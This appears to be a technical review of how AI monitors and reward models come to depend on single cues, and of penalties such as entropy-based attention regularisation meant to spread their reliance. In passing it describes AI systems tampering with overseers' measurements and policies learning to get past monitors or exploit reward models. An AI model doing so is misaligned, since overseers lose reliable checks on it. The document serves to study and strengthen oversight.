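# Training monitors and reward models to rely on many features instead of one

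## How a monitor or reward model comes to depend on one cue

A monitor is a classifier or language model that judges whether another AI system's text, actions or internal states are harmful or deceptive. A reward model learns from human preferences to score answers, and developers use the scores to train a language model, known as the policy, or to select among its answers. Monitors and reward models learn mostly from examples. A model can get nearly all its training examples right by relying on one easy cue, such as a particular word or an apologetic tone, and then fail when that cue no longer indicates what it did in training. Researchers have proposed penalties, extra terms in the training objective, that should push a model to use more of the evidence.

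A hate speech detector might flag the sentence "As a Muslim woman, I agree", which contains two identity terms but no hate. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* to illustrate a common error. They also show a real case in which BERT, an early language model they had trained to detect hate speech, flagged a harmless message because of the word "Girl", when it should have relied on the words "adore" and "you".

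Part of the cause is how people collect the data. They search for posts using keywords that include names of groups, so the corpus has many hateful posts that mention women and few harmless ones. A test set held out from the same corpus has the same slant and hides the problem. On held-out posts from an Italian misogyny corpus, BERT reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 82 out of 100. On artificial sentences that put each identity term into hateful and harmless templates equally often, its score fell to 40. Among sentences with the same identity term, it distinguished hateful from harmless slightly worse than chance.

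Newer systems have the problem too. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services in 2024 and found that the services often relied on group names. One Google service flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people, although 200 of them were harmless. Another Google service, Perspective, missed three quarters of the hateful sentences in the same dataset, where most of the hate is implicit. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that innocent uses of "charge" and "punish" set off similar false alarms in a recent guard model (a monitor that screens prompts and answers), although some of the benchmark's labels were debatable.

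A monitor can also raise false alarms without relying on one cue. Hu (2026) found in *Safety-Flag* that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, flagged 85% of harmless content across seven benchmarks. That looks more like a general tendency to flag than a response to particular words.

Better training data is the obvious fix for the problem with the Muslim woman's sentence. The guard model in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) learns from pairs in which a harmful prompt has a benign twin on the same topic, with the same alarming vocabulary where possible, and only the intent differs. The source pool holds 155,769 such twins. The pairing makes the shared vocabulary useless as a cue, but it works only on cues that both prompts share, and the benign twins may introduce new ones. The recipe for a benign twin calls for four to six real statutes, cases, agencies or datasets, so a guard could in principle learn that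 a cited statute means "harmless". A penalty would be attractive if it worked without anyone naming the cue in advance.

### Training from labels and from preferences

To train a monitor, developers collect labelled examples and adjust a neural network until its outputs match the labels. For each example the network gives some probability $p$ to the correct label, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p$. A probability of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.51, and a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01. The gradient of this loss with respect to the network's raw score is proportional in size to $1-p$, so it shrinks as the network becomes confident in the correct answer. If the network can label almost every training post correctly from the word "women" alone, little gradient remains for learning anything about "adore". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues,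 2020) makes the same point about cross-entropy in general, that it encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

Some monitors are used without fine-tuning. Hu's general-purpose models received only an instruction and a choice between "flag" and "do not flag". A training penalty can help such a monitor only if someone fine-tunes it.

Reward models usually learn from pairs. A person sees two answers to a prompt $x$ and picks the better one, $y^+$, over the other, $y^-$. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns the two scores into a probability:

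$$p(y^+ \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, and training maximizes the probability of the human choices. Suppose the preferred answer scores 1.5 and the other 0.5. The gap is 1, the probability is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If training widens the gap to 3, the probability rises to 0.95 and the loss drops to 0.05. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding any constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the fit, as *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out.

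The formula also gives the same loss whichever feature produces the gap. Suppose the preferred answer is more accurate and, unlike the other answer, opens with an apology. A reward model that gives one point for accuracy and one that gives one point for an apology both produce a gap of 1, so they get the same loss on this pair. Length is another such cue.

More data of the same kind will not necessarily help. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) makes this argument about direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The policy can learn to favour a cue because preferred answers contain more of it, or because the cue correlates with qualities people care about. Both are properties of the distribution the pairs come from, so drawing more pairs from it does not change them.

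### Proxies, shortcuts and complete correlation

A proxy is a cue that correlates with the right label in training but is not what the label means. Shortcut learning means relying on a proxy that works on the training distribution but fails elsewhere. The idea is much older than the name. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues collected cases from vision, language and game-playing and argued that they were all one phenomenon.

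"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example of a network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules can separate them, based on shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or position. A simple fully connected network learned position. It did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to chance when the shapes moved. Tests on images with the original layout could not have revealed which rule it learned, because all three rules classify those images correctly.

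A cue can correlate with the label in the training data without the trained model relying on it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests for reliance by having a language model edit the cue out of the text while keeping the meaning, then checking whether the classifier's prediction changes. One such cue is the word "never" in MNLI, a dataset where a model decides whether one sentence contradicts another. The word is associated with contradiction, with an odds ratio of 2.86. Of ten candidate cues, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on six. *UNMASK* also searched for correlated cues in RewardBench2, a set of preference data for reward models, and found surface patterns there as well, but did not run the editing test on them.

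Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient-trained networks to use the simplest predictive feature and ignore others that predict equally well. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature. They then trained networks on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, where either half was enough to predict the label. The networks used only the digit, since shuffling the digits reduced performance to chance while shuffling the vehicles made essentially no difference.

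Underspecification occurs when several different rules fit the training data equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that models which differ only in their random seed can score the same on held-out data but behave differently in use. They distinguish this from a structural conflict, in which getting the best possible score on the training distribution requires using the proxy. Their example is a skin cancer classifier that looks for the ink doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The ink may carry information that the rest of the image lacks, in which case a model that ignores it will do worse on the original data.

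A penalty can steer the model to a better rule without lowering training accuracy when the problem is pure underspecification, but it has to lower accuracy somewhat when there is a structural conflict. In that case, a developer who chooses models by ordinary validation accuracy will tend to switch the penalty off.

In the extreme case, complete correlation, the proxy and the intended feature always agree in the labelled training data. The disagreement rate is the share of new examples on which the two give different answers. If a rule based on identity terms and a true hate rule differ on 100 of 1,000 new messages, the rate is 0.1. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, call this the mix rate. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) uses the "spurious ratio", which is one minus the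 mix rate. It is 1 under complete correlation and 0.5 when the proxy has no predictive value.

### Three ways the data can change

A distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. Three kinds are common in oversight, and a method that handles one may not help with another.

A proxy that matches the label in training can stop matching it later. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) is about AI systems that interfere with the measurements their overseers rely on, so that a task looks successful when it is not. A monitor that has seen only honest measurements may learn to check whether the sensors report success instead of whether the task succeeded. Both rules give the same answer on every training example, but they give different answers once a system tampers.

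The data can also come from a new domain, where the familiar cues may be missing. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested guard models on requests to write misinformation in many languages. One guard flagged fewer than 10% of the requests in Igbo, while rates in other languages often exceeded 30–50%. It seems more likely that the guard was trained on too little Igbo to learn good cues than that a cue reversed its meaning. In that case, spreading its reliance over more cues would not obviously help.

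Optimisation-induced shift arises because a policy is trained or selected to score well on the reward model. The simplest form is best-of-$n$ selection, which draws $n$ answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback instead updates the policy towards high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy. Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates. For example, suppose 5% of a policy's answers contain a cue that the reward model overrates so much that any answer with the cue outscores every answer without it. With $n = 32$, the probability that the selected answer contains the cue is $1-0.95^{32}$, or about 81%.

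Eisenstein and colleagues report a case in which every reward model in a group gave a good score to a wordy reply that did not answer the question. Training a policy to avoid a monitor's alarms would put the same pressure on the monitor.

### What "many features" can mean

The phrase covers at least three different aims, and papers do not always say which one they have in mind.

A single model can use several cues at once. A hate speech detector that does this weighs the identity term, the verb and the rest of the sentence, so the word "Muslim" alone doesn't determine its output. Shah and colleagues note that when a decision boundary uses all the features, each example can also change more before the model misclassifies it. However, the identity term still influences the output, and the model can still fail if a shift in the data makes several cues misleading at once.

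Alternatively, several models can each use a different cue. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of training photographs in which cows always stand on grass and camels on sand. One classifier learns to use the animal and another the background, and the label of a single cow in the desert shows which classifier to keep. Together the classifiers cover several features without any one of them needing to use many, but someone has to supply the label.

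Alternatively, one model can use only the cues that are stable across settings, though this may well leave it with fewer features than before. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) divides text data into two training environments in which the shortcut correlates with the label to different degrees, so that a penalty can detect the instability. If keyword searches had biased both environments equally, the identity term would have looked stable.

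Four families of penalty pursue these aims:

- Attention penalties charge a single model for building its picture of a sentence from only a few words, as in the method that Attanasio and colleagues tested on hate speech detectors.
- Input-gradient penalties train several models side by side and charge them when their outputs are sensitive to the same features, the approach of Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*.
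- Gradient-agreement penalties charge a model when the gradients of its loss differ from one training environment to another.
- Disagreement penalties make several hypotheses fit the same labelled data while giving different answers on unlabelled examples from the new distribution, as Lee and colleagues and Daniels and colleagues do.

Attention and input-gradient penalties need only the ordinary training set, which makes them easy to apply but also means they can't identify which cue people intended. Teney and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. If bird shapes and blue skies predict the label "bird" equally well, the data give no reason to prefer the shape. The missing information has to come later, for instance from a small labelled set from the new distribution, used to choose between models.

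## What theory says about why one feature wins and what a penalty can change

Cross-entropy leaves little gradient once a network labels its training examples confidently. A case with two features shows how this lets one feature crowd out the other, and why evening out the two may not be enough.

### Gradient starvation

Suppose a monitor has to tell harmful messages ($y = +1$) from harmless ones ($y = -1$), and each message has two measurable features. The first equals $2y$ and the second equals $0.5y$. Either one predicts the label perfectly, but the first is four times as large. The monitor computes a linear score, $s = w_1(2y) + w_2(0.5y)$, and gives the correct label the probability $p = \sigma(ys)$, where

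$$ys = 2w_1 + 0.5w_2$$

Gradient descent on $-\log p$ increases $w_1$ at a rate proportional to $2(1-p)$ and $w_2$ at a rate proportional to $0.5(1-p)$. If both weights start at zero, $w_1$ is always four times $w_2$. The first feature is also four times as large as the second, so it contributes 16 times as much to the score.

By the time $p$ reaches 0.99, the weights are about 2.16 and 0.54, and the contributions are about 4.32 and 0.27. The factor $1-p$ has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, so both weights now grow fifty times more slowly than at the start. With only the second feature, the model would need a weight of 9.2 to reach the same confidence.

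Now suppose the strong feature reverses sign after deployment. The score for a harmful message becomes $-4.32 + 0.27$, or about $-4.05$, and the monitor classifies the message as harmless with high confidence. A penalty that made the two contributions equal in size would only bring the score to zero, a tie. Getting the right answer requires a third cue or some reason to weight the second feature more than the first.

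In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) say that one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. This happens in the example, where making the first feature $4y$ instead of $2y$ would lower the second weight to 0.14 at the same confidence. They prove that the stronger of two features starves the weaker one under cross-entropy when each example carries mainly one of them, with a slight overlap. Their proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, penalizes large scores. It would not change the 4 to 1 ratio above, because any gradient that passes through the score moves the two weights in the same proportion.

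The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where the stronger feature is the more frequent one. That version fits the hate speech corpora collected by keyword search well, because an identity term appears in a large share of the hateful posts while any particular hostile verb appears in few.

The same algebra applies to reward models. The Bradley-Terry loss uses the difference in each feature between the preferred and the rejected answer. If preferred answers are usually much longer and slightly more accurate, length corresponds to $2y$.

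Pezeshki and colleagues show that a small change in the data can make a network rely on one feature. They trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units on two curved, interlocking groups of points. When a straight line could not separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line just fitted between the groups, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

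Starvation can also be useful, because ignoring weak features protects the network from overfitting if the strong feature stays reliable. Pezeshki and colleagues borrow a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can reach zero training loss by learning chess or by learning to follow the arrows. They don't object to the network learning the arrows, only to its failure to learn chess as well. This is roughly the argument for penalties that add features instead of removing them.

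### A perfect feature can still lose

In the example above, the training labels fit both features. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can learn to rely mainly on a proxy even when the labels contradict it.

One experiment used 1,000 synthetic training examples with 300 input dimensions. One dimension always equalled the label. Another, the proxy, was ten times larger but matched the label only 90% of the time, and the rest were noise. A linear model fitted every training example. On test data where the proxy matched the label only 10% of the time, the model's accuracy was below 40%, even after 50,000 passes over the training data.

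The proxy wins because, when a linear model can separate the data, cross-entropy drives the model towards the smallest weights that give every example a margin (the score times the label, $ys$) of at least 1. A weight of 0.1 on the proxy moves the score by 1, while the perfect feature needs a weight of 1 to do the same. The model can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the proxy for the 900 or so examples where it works and fitting the other 100 through chance patterns in the noise. Puli and colleagues prove that if the proxy is large enough and reliable enough, the model depends more on it than on the perfect feature.

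Their remedy is a family of losses that push every example towards the same margin. They prove that a linear model with equal margins on all examples uses only the perfect feature, provided there are fewer dimensions than examples. This result depends on the 100 examples where the proxy disagrees with the label. If the proxy had always agreed with the label, many mixtures of the two features would have given equal margins, and the loss would not have favoured any one of them.

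### Extreme simplicity bias, and what ensembles do about it

For more controlled tests, Shah and colleagues used a synthetic counterpart to their digit-and-vehicle images, in which each example was a list of numbers. A "linear" number was positive for one class and negative for the other. A "slab" number fell into five or seven bands that alternated between the classes, so a classifier needed four or six straight pieces to separate them. Each slab number alone could predict the label perfectly.

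Shah and colleagues trained networks on one linear number and many slab numbers, and the networks used only the linear one. Randomizing all the slab numbers did not change any predictions, even when there were 249 of them. When the researchers made the linear number less reliable, so that it could give at most 95% accuracy, the networks scored about 95%, although the same networks reached nearly 100% when the linear number was removed from the data. A search over 180 combinations of training settings did not fix this.

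An obvious remedy is to train several networks independently and average their outputs. Shah and colleagues tested this on two datasets where a single network scored about 75%:

- In the first, every feature was a five-band slab, so all were equally simple. Networks with different random starting weights picked different slabs. Ensembles of five and ten improved accuracy by roughly 15% and 20%.
- In the second, there was one noisy linear number and many perfect seven-band slabs. Every network picked the linear number. Ensembles of three, five and ten stayed at 75%.

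The 75% accuracy on the second dataset is the most a network can get from the linear number alone. That number carried no information for half of the examples, so a network that used only it guessed on those and got the rest right, which gives $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. Averaging ten such networks cannot help, because they all guess on the same examples.

Ensembles of independently trained models are useful when chance decides which feature each model learns, which requires several features of about equal simplicity. Otherwise, something has to make the models learn different features. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, trained models one after another, each on features that the earlier ones had not used, and the resulting ensemble was much more robust to random noise. On the digit-and-vehicle images, *From the Loss Landscape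 to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a spectral method that gets networks to use the vehicle. The bias therefore seems to come from standard training rather than from an inability of the networks to represent the harder feature.

### Which features networks prefer

*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that researchers use several non-equivalent notions of simplicity, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) says the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut. Two recent theories are more specific about what makes a model rely on one feature over others.

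Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from how available it is, meaning how easily a network can extract it. They built datasets in which the intended feature was right 90% of the time, and varied the accuracy and size of a second feature. When the second feature was 64 times larger, networks relied on it more than a statistically optimal classifier would, even though it was right only 85% of the time. This bias was stronger in deeper networks. In images, objects that covered more pixels were more available, which may be why image classifiers so often use the background.

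Hermann and colleagues also found that linear models were relatively unbiased, which seems to contradict Puli and colleagues and the two-feature example. This is probably because the classes in their data overlap. When classes overlap, cross-entropy has one best set of weights, and a linear model can offset a difference in feature size by giving the larger feature a smaller weight. When a feature separates the classes perfectly, no finite set of weights is best, and the size of the features influences which solution training approaches. The same is true for a monitor that reaches 100% accuracy on its training set.

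The other theory concerns the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of the labels. A rule costs a fixed number of bits to write down, $L$, plus some number of wasted bits $D$ for each of the $N$ training examples, because its predictions are imperfect. The network should learn the rule with the lowest total,

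$$L + N \cdot D$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hate speech detector can use one of two rules. A rule based on identity terms takes 100 bits to encode and wastes 0.5 bits per post. A rule based on meaning takes 1,100 bits and wastes 0.1 bits per post. The identity rule uses fewer bits in total up to 2,500 posts, and the meaning rule uses fewer beyond that. But there may be a third rule that also recognises which forum each post came from and uses the share of hateful posts there. If it takes 20,000 bits and wastes none, it uses the fewest bits beyond 189,000 posts, so having more data makes the detector less reliable on new forums.

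Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of digits with two added cues, an easy-to-learn colour and a hard-to-learn set of watermarks. They varied how complex and how predictive the cues were, and compared the dataset sizes at which networks switched features with the sizes the theory predicted. The correlation was 0.976. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden jump. The theory also covers only rules that use separate features, so it explains little yet about a network that blends several partly reliable cues.

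If the features are completely correlated, so that the identity rule and the meaning rule fit every post equally well, both rules waste the same number of bits. The rule that takes fewer bits to describe then wins at any $N$.

### From small networks to language models

Most of these theorems concern networks with one hidden layer, or networks that behave as if they were linear in their weights. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) is still limited to two-layer networks, but it extends the proofs to data that no straight line can separate and suggests that training to a very small loss may strengthen the bias.

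Earlier work suggests that something similar happens in transformers, the architecture behind language models. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews studies which found that transformers are more biased towards simple functions than an older type of language network, and that large pretrained models tend to use shortcuts on simple reasoning tasks. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes another recent study that used this bias to construct datasets that transformers fail to learn from noisy examples. However, *Position* (2026) warns that the real bias could be towards patterns that are frequent in the training data, and that simple patterns may happen to be frequent. If so, rebalancing the data might do more than any penalty on simplicity.

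Pretraining is the biggest difference between the theory's setting and a modern monitor. The weights in the two-feature example started at zero, whereas a monitor fine-tuned from a language model starts with many features already in place. It may be able to use the meaning of a sentence about as easily as the presence of one word. Marty and colleagues argue that pretraining lets a network adopt complex rules with less data.

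In a small experiment, Shah and colleagues started training from weights that already used the slab numbers, then added the linear number to the data. The networks that started closest to the slab solution kept some of their reliance on slabs, but they all came to use the linear number as well. Hermann and colleagues found that pretrained image networks still depended on backgrounds. So pretraining probably weakens the effect without removing it, but we can't tell from these experiments how much it would weaken the effect in a language model fine-tuned to detect deception.

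### What the labelled data cannot decide

Knowing why the proxy wins does not tell us whether a penalty can make the intended feature win instead. There is a general argument that under complete correlation it cannot, at least on its own:

1. Two rules, the intended one and the proxy, give the same label to every training example.
2. The penalty depends only on the training examples and the model.
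3. Therefore, if people had meant the proxy all along, the training data and the penalty would have been exactly the same, and so would the trained model.
4. The two rules require different answers on some new examples. Whatever the model does there, it is right under one intention to the extent that it is wrong under the other.

In the earlier case, an identity-term rule and a true hate rule differ on 100 of 1,000 new messages. A detector that follows the hate rule on 90 of those 100 gets 90 right if people intended the hate rule, and 10 right if they intended the identity-term rule. No penalty can raise both numbers, because they always add up to 100.

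People know that nobody would ever intend the rule "flag identity terms", but the labels do not contain that information. It has to come from another source, and common sense about the task is one possibility.

The second premise also allows a penalty against simple rules to succeed by luck, because the penalty will favour the intended rule whenever the proxy happens to be simpler. This may well be the usual case. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026), a theoretical account of shortcuts in language models, assumes that shortcuts are much easier to learn than real reasoning. In the watermark experiments, however, the intended feature was simpler, so a penalty on simplicity would have pushed the network towards the watermarks.

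The results of Puli and colleagues do not conflict with the argument. Their proxy failed on a tenth of the training examples, so the first premise was false. A better loss can make use of labelled examples that separate the two rules, even if there are only a few, but it can't help if there are none.

Teney and colleagues accept the argument but choose between models in a second step, after training, so the penalty only has to ensure that the right rule is among the candidates. One labelled example can be enough to make that choice, as with the cow in the desert.

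The weak point is the list of candidates. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* points out that the second step cannot recover a rule that the first step missed, and that candidates can differ from one another without any of them being good. Suppose two new messages are both harmful. Three candidates could label them harmful and harmless, harmless and harmful, and harmless and harmless. No two candidates agree on more than one message, so they meet even a strict standard of diversity, yet none gets more than half right. The paper proves that this generalises, so with 1,000 new examples there can be 1,999 diverse candidates that all do no better than chance.

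That is a worst case, and real networks do not choose among all possible labellings at random. It does mean that getting a sensible rule onto the list depends mostly on the network's own biases. In the paper's experiments on images, the choice of architecture and pretraining mattered a great deal, while using more than two candidates brought no meaningful improvement. The reply therefore holds only if the intended rule is among the first few alternatives the network finds and someone can label examples on which the candidates disagree. For a monitor meant to catch deception, getting those labels may be the harder part.

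### When spreading reliance helps

A single monitor that uses many cues removes the need to choose between candidates, provided the good cues outweigh the bad ones. Whether they do depends on how the cues fail.

Suppose a monitor takes a majority vote of five cues, and each cue is wrong on 10% of new examples. If they fail independently, the vote is wrong only when at least three fail at once:

$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.0086$$

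If five cues are each wrong on 10% of examples and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 0.86% of the time. If all five fail on the same examples, the vote is wrong 10% of the time, no better than a single cue. If all five fail together on 5% of examples, and fail independently on the rest often enough to bring each cue's total error to 10%, the vote is still wrong about 5.1% of the time.

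Spreading reliance across cues can also make a monitor worse. Suppose a monitor takes a majority vote of five cues, where one is perfect and the other four fail together on 10% of examples. Its error rate is 10%, but it would make no errors if it used only the perfect cue. If the four each failed on 10% of examples independently, the vote would be wrong only 0.37% of the time, which is a small loss of accuracy for not having to know which cue is perfect.

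In oversight, there are reasons to expect different cues to fail on the same examples. Cues that come from the same keyword search share its slant, reward models trained on the same preferences tend to share errors, and a policy that learns to get past a monitor gains most from answers that mislead several cues at once. A developer can't measure this overlap on the training set, because under complete correlation none of the cues fails there. Measuring it requires labelled examples from the new distribution.

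## Penalties that spread attention or restrain a single model

Even when relying on several cues would help, a developer needs to penalize something that reflects how many cues a model uses. With one model and one training set, the obvious candidates are the model's attention weights and the size of its output score. Both take little compute, and neither requires anyone to identify the proxy, but it is less clear that either one measures how many cues the model relies on.

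### How entropy-based attention regularization works

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer builds a new representation of every token as a weighted average over the tokens in the sentence. The weights, called attention weights, sum to 1. A layer does this several times in parallel, and each set of weights belongs to a "head".

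Attanasio and colleagues argue that when a detector overfits to a word such as "Girl", it builds the representation of that word from a narrow context, mostly the word itself. Their penalty, entropy-based attention regularization (EAR), pushes every token to draw on more of the sentence. It uses entropy to measure how evenly a token spreads its attention. The entropy is 0 if one token receives all the weight, and $\log n$ if $n$ tokens receive equal shares. For each training sentence, EAR takes five steps:

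1. Average the attention weights over the heads in a layer. Call the average weight from token $i$ to token $j$ $a'_{ij}$.
2. Apply a softmax, which exponentiates these averages and rescales them to sum to 1.
3. Compute the entropy $H_i$ of the result for each token.
4. Average the entropies of all the tokens in the layer to get $H^\ell$.
5. Add up the layers, multiply by a strength $\alpha$, and subtract the result from the classification loss $\mathcal{L}_C$.

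$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{a'_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{a'_{ik}}}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij}\log a_{ij}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_C - \alpha\sum_\ell H^\ell$$

The softmax in the second step is a problem because it flattens the averages. They already sum to 1, since the attention weights have been through one softmax. Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens and one of them receives all the attention. The averages are one 1 and nineteen 0s, and the second softmax turns them into $e/(e+19) = 0.125$ and nineteen values of 0.046. The entropy is then about 2.95, compared with $\log 20$, or 3.00, for perfectly even attention, so the published formula barely separates concentrated attention from spread attention. Without the second softmax, the entropies would be 0 and 3.00.

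This also makes the penalty small. Attanasio and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.01$ and a BERT with 12 layers. For a 20-token sentence, going from fully concentrated to fully even attention in every layer would lower the loss by about 0.005, the same reduction as raising the probability of the correct label from 0.990 to 0.995. The penalty still favours even attention, and it could matter late in training, when the classification loss is also close to zero. But its small size is a reason to look for other explanations of EAR's results. One possibility is training time, because the reported EAR models trained for 20 passes over the data without early stopping, whereas the standard settings stopped training after five passes without improvement in validation loss.

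### What EAR did for hate speech detectors

Attanasio and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on three sets of tweets. Two were labelled for misogyny, one with 4,000 tweets in English and the other with 5,000 in Italian. The third had about 5,100 English tweets covering many target groups, and 88% of them were hateful. They trained each model with ten random seeds. Their main test used the artificial sentences that balance hateful and harmless uses of each identity term.

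They report two scores, subgroup AUC and weighted F1. Subgroup AUC is the probability, in percent, that a model ranks a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one with the same identity term, averaged over terms. Random guessing scores 50. Weighted F1 depends on which sentences the model flags. The list-based penalty in the table is an earlier method that needs a list of identity terms.

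| Training data | Score on artificial sentences | Plain BERT | List-based penalty | EAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English misogyny | Subgroup AUC | 70.97 | 78.11 | 80.08 |
| English misogyny | Weighted F1 | 58.19 | 51.88 | 62.59 |
| Italian misogyny | Subgroup AUC | 47.30 | 45.54 | 48.59 |
| Italian misogyny | Weighted F1 | 39.72 | 46.34 | 40.64 |
| Many targets | Subgroup AUC | 69.38 | 56.15 | 74.31 |
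| Many targets | Weighted F1 | 50.24 | 33.79 | 40.09 |

The best result was for English misogyny detection, where AUC rose by nine points and improved for every identity term. In Italian, EAR left the detector slightly worse than chance, even though its F1 on held-out tweets rose from 81.6 to 83.3. A developer who looked only at held-out data would have thought that the penalty worked.

On the many-target data, the two scores moved in opposite directions. Half of the artificial sentences are hateful, so one can estimate from the F1 scores how much each model flagged. Plain BERT flagged about 31% of the hateful sentences and 26% of the harmless ones, while BERT with EAR flagged about 98% and 93%. These estimates are rough because the published scores are averages over ten runs, but they suggest that the detector with EAR ranks sentences better and flags nearly everything. A different threshold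 might fix the over-flagging, but choosing one would require data without the slant of the training set.

The same calculation for the English misogyny data suggests that EAR raised the share of hateful sentences caught from about 75% to 86%, while false alarms stayed at about 56–57%. The higher catch rate fits the paper's report that false negatives fell by 15% on average. The steady false alarm rate fits less well with the method's purpose, which was to stop detectors from flagging harmless mentions of a group. However, Attanasio and colleagues give examples of real tweets where EAR removed a false alarm, including one by a woman describing herself as a victim of abuse.

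### Penalties that use a list of words

The list-based method comes from Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*. It penalizes the effect of a listed word on the output instead of the attention it receives. To measure a word's importance $\phi(w)$, the method masks the word and records how much the hate score falls, averaged over versions of the sentence in which a language model has replaced the neighbouring words. Training then minimizes

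$$\mathcal{L}_C + \alpha\sum_{w} \phi(w)^2$$

where the sum covers the identity terms in the sentence. The word can still matter in combination with its neighbours, since the averaging removes those combined effects from $\phi$.

Kennedy and colleagues trained BERT on posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech, then tested it on 12,500 New York Times articles that contained at least one of 25 identity terms and that they assumed were harmless. Plain BERT classified 77.8% of the articles correctly. Deleting the identity terms from all the text raised this to 89.8%, but the share of hateful Gab posts that BERT caught fell from 66.8% to 60.1%. A weak penalty ($\alpha = 0.1$) gave 83.2% on the articles and slightly improved F1 on Gab, from 67.9 to 69.5. A penalty ten times stronger gave 90.1% on the articles and an F1 of 66.7. The penalty therefore kept more of the useful information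 than deletion did, but strengthening it improved accuracy on the articles while lowering F1 on Gab.

The method's obvious weakness is that it depends on the list. When Attanasio and colleagues removed just "woman" and "women" from it, subgroup AUC on the English misogyny data fell from 78.11 to 68.58, below plain BERT's. Its results also varied more between random seeds than EAR's did, with a standard deviation of 37% against 13%. For Italian, they machine-translated the list. With that list, the method had a lower AUC than plain BERT but a higher weighted F1 than EAR, so neither method was clearly better.

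EAR's entropy measure can help build a list of words. Attanasio and colleagues looked for the words with the lowest average attention entropy in ordinary fine-tuned detectors and found slurs, sexual terms and words such as "girls" and "shut". Many of these appeared almost only in hateful posts, but they were not especially common, so a frequency count would have missed them. The researchers warn against treating such a list as complete.

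### Is more even attention better?

EAR is based on the assumption that a wider context is fairer. Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Should We Attend More or Less?*, using BERT and RoBERTa detectors of sexist or toxic text. After training, they multiplied the inputs to the attention softmax by a factor $\beta$, which evens out the attention when it is below 1 and sharpens it when it is above 1. This changes the attention the model actually uses, so it tests the assumption more directly than EAR's compressed measure does.

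They chose the $\beta$ that made predictions change least when they swapped the gender words in a sentence, as long as validation performance fell by less than 3%. On a set of about 16,000 tweets, the best value was 0.5 for BERT and 4 for RoBERTa, so BERT became fairer with more even attention and RoBERTa with sharper attention.

Their explanation is that widening the context helps when the narrow context already contains the stereotyped word, and harms when widening brings that word in. This seems right to me arithmetically too, because if every token attends evenly to the whole sentence, every token's representation includes some of the word "women".

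### Attention weights and what a model relies on

A more basic objection is that attention weights may not show what a model relies on. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of a word's importance. They could also replace a trained model's attention weights with very different ones and get nearly the same predictions.

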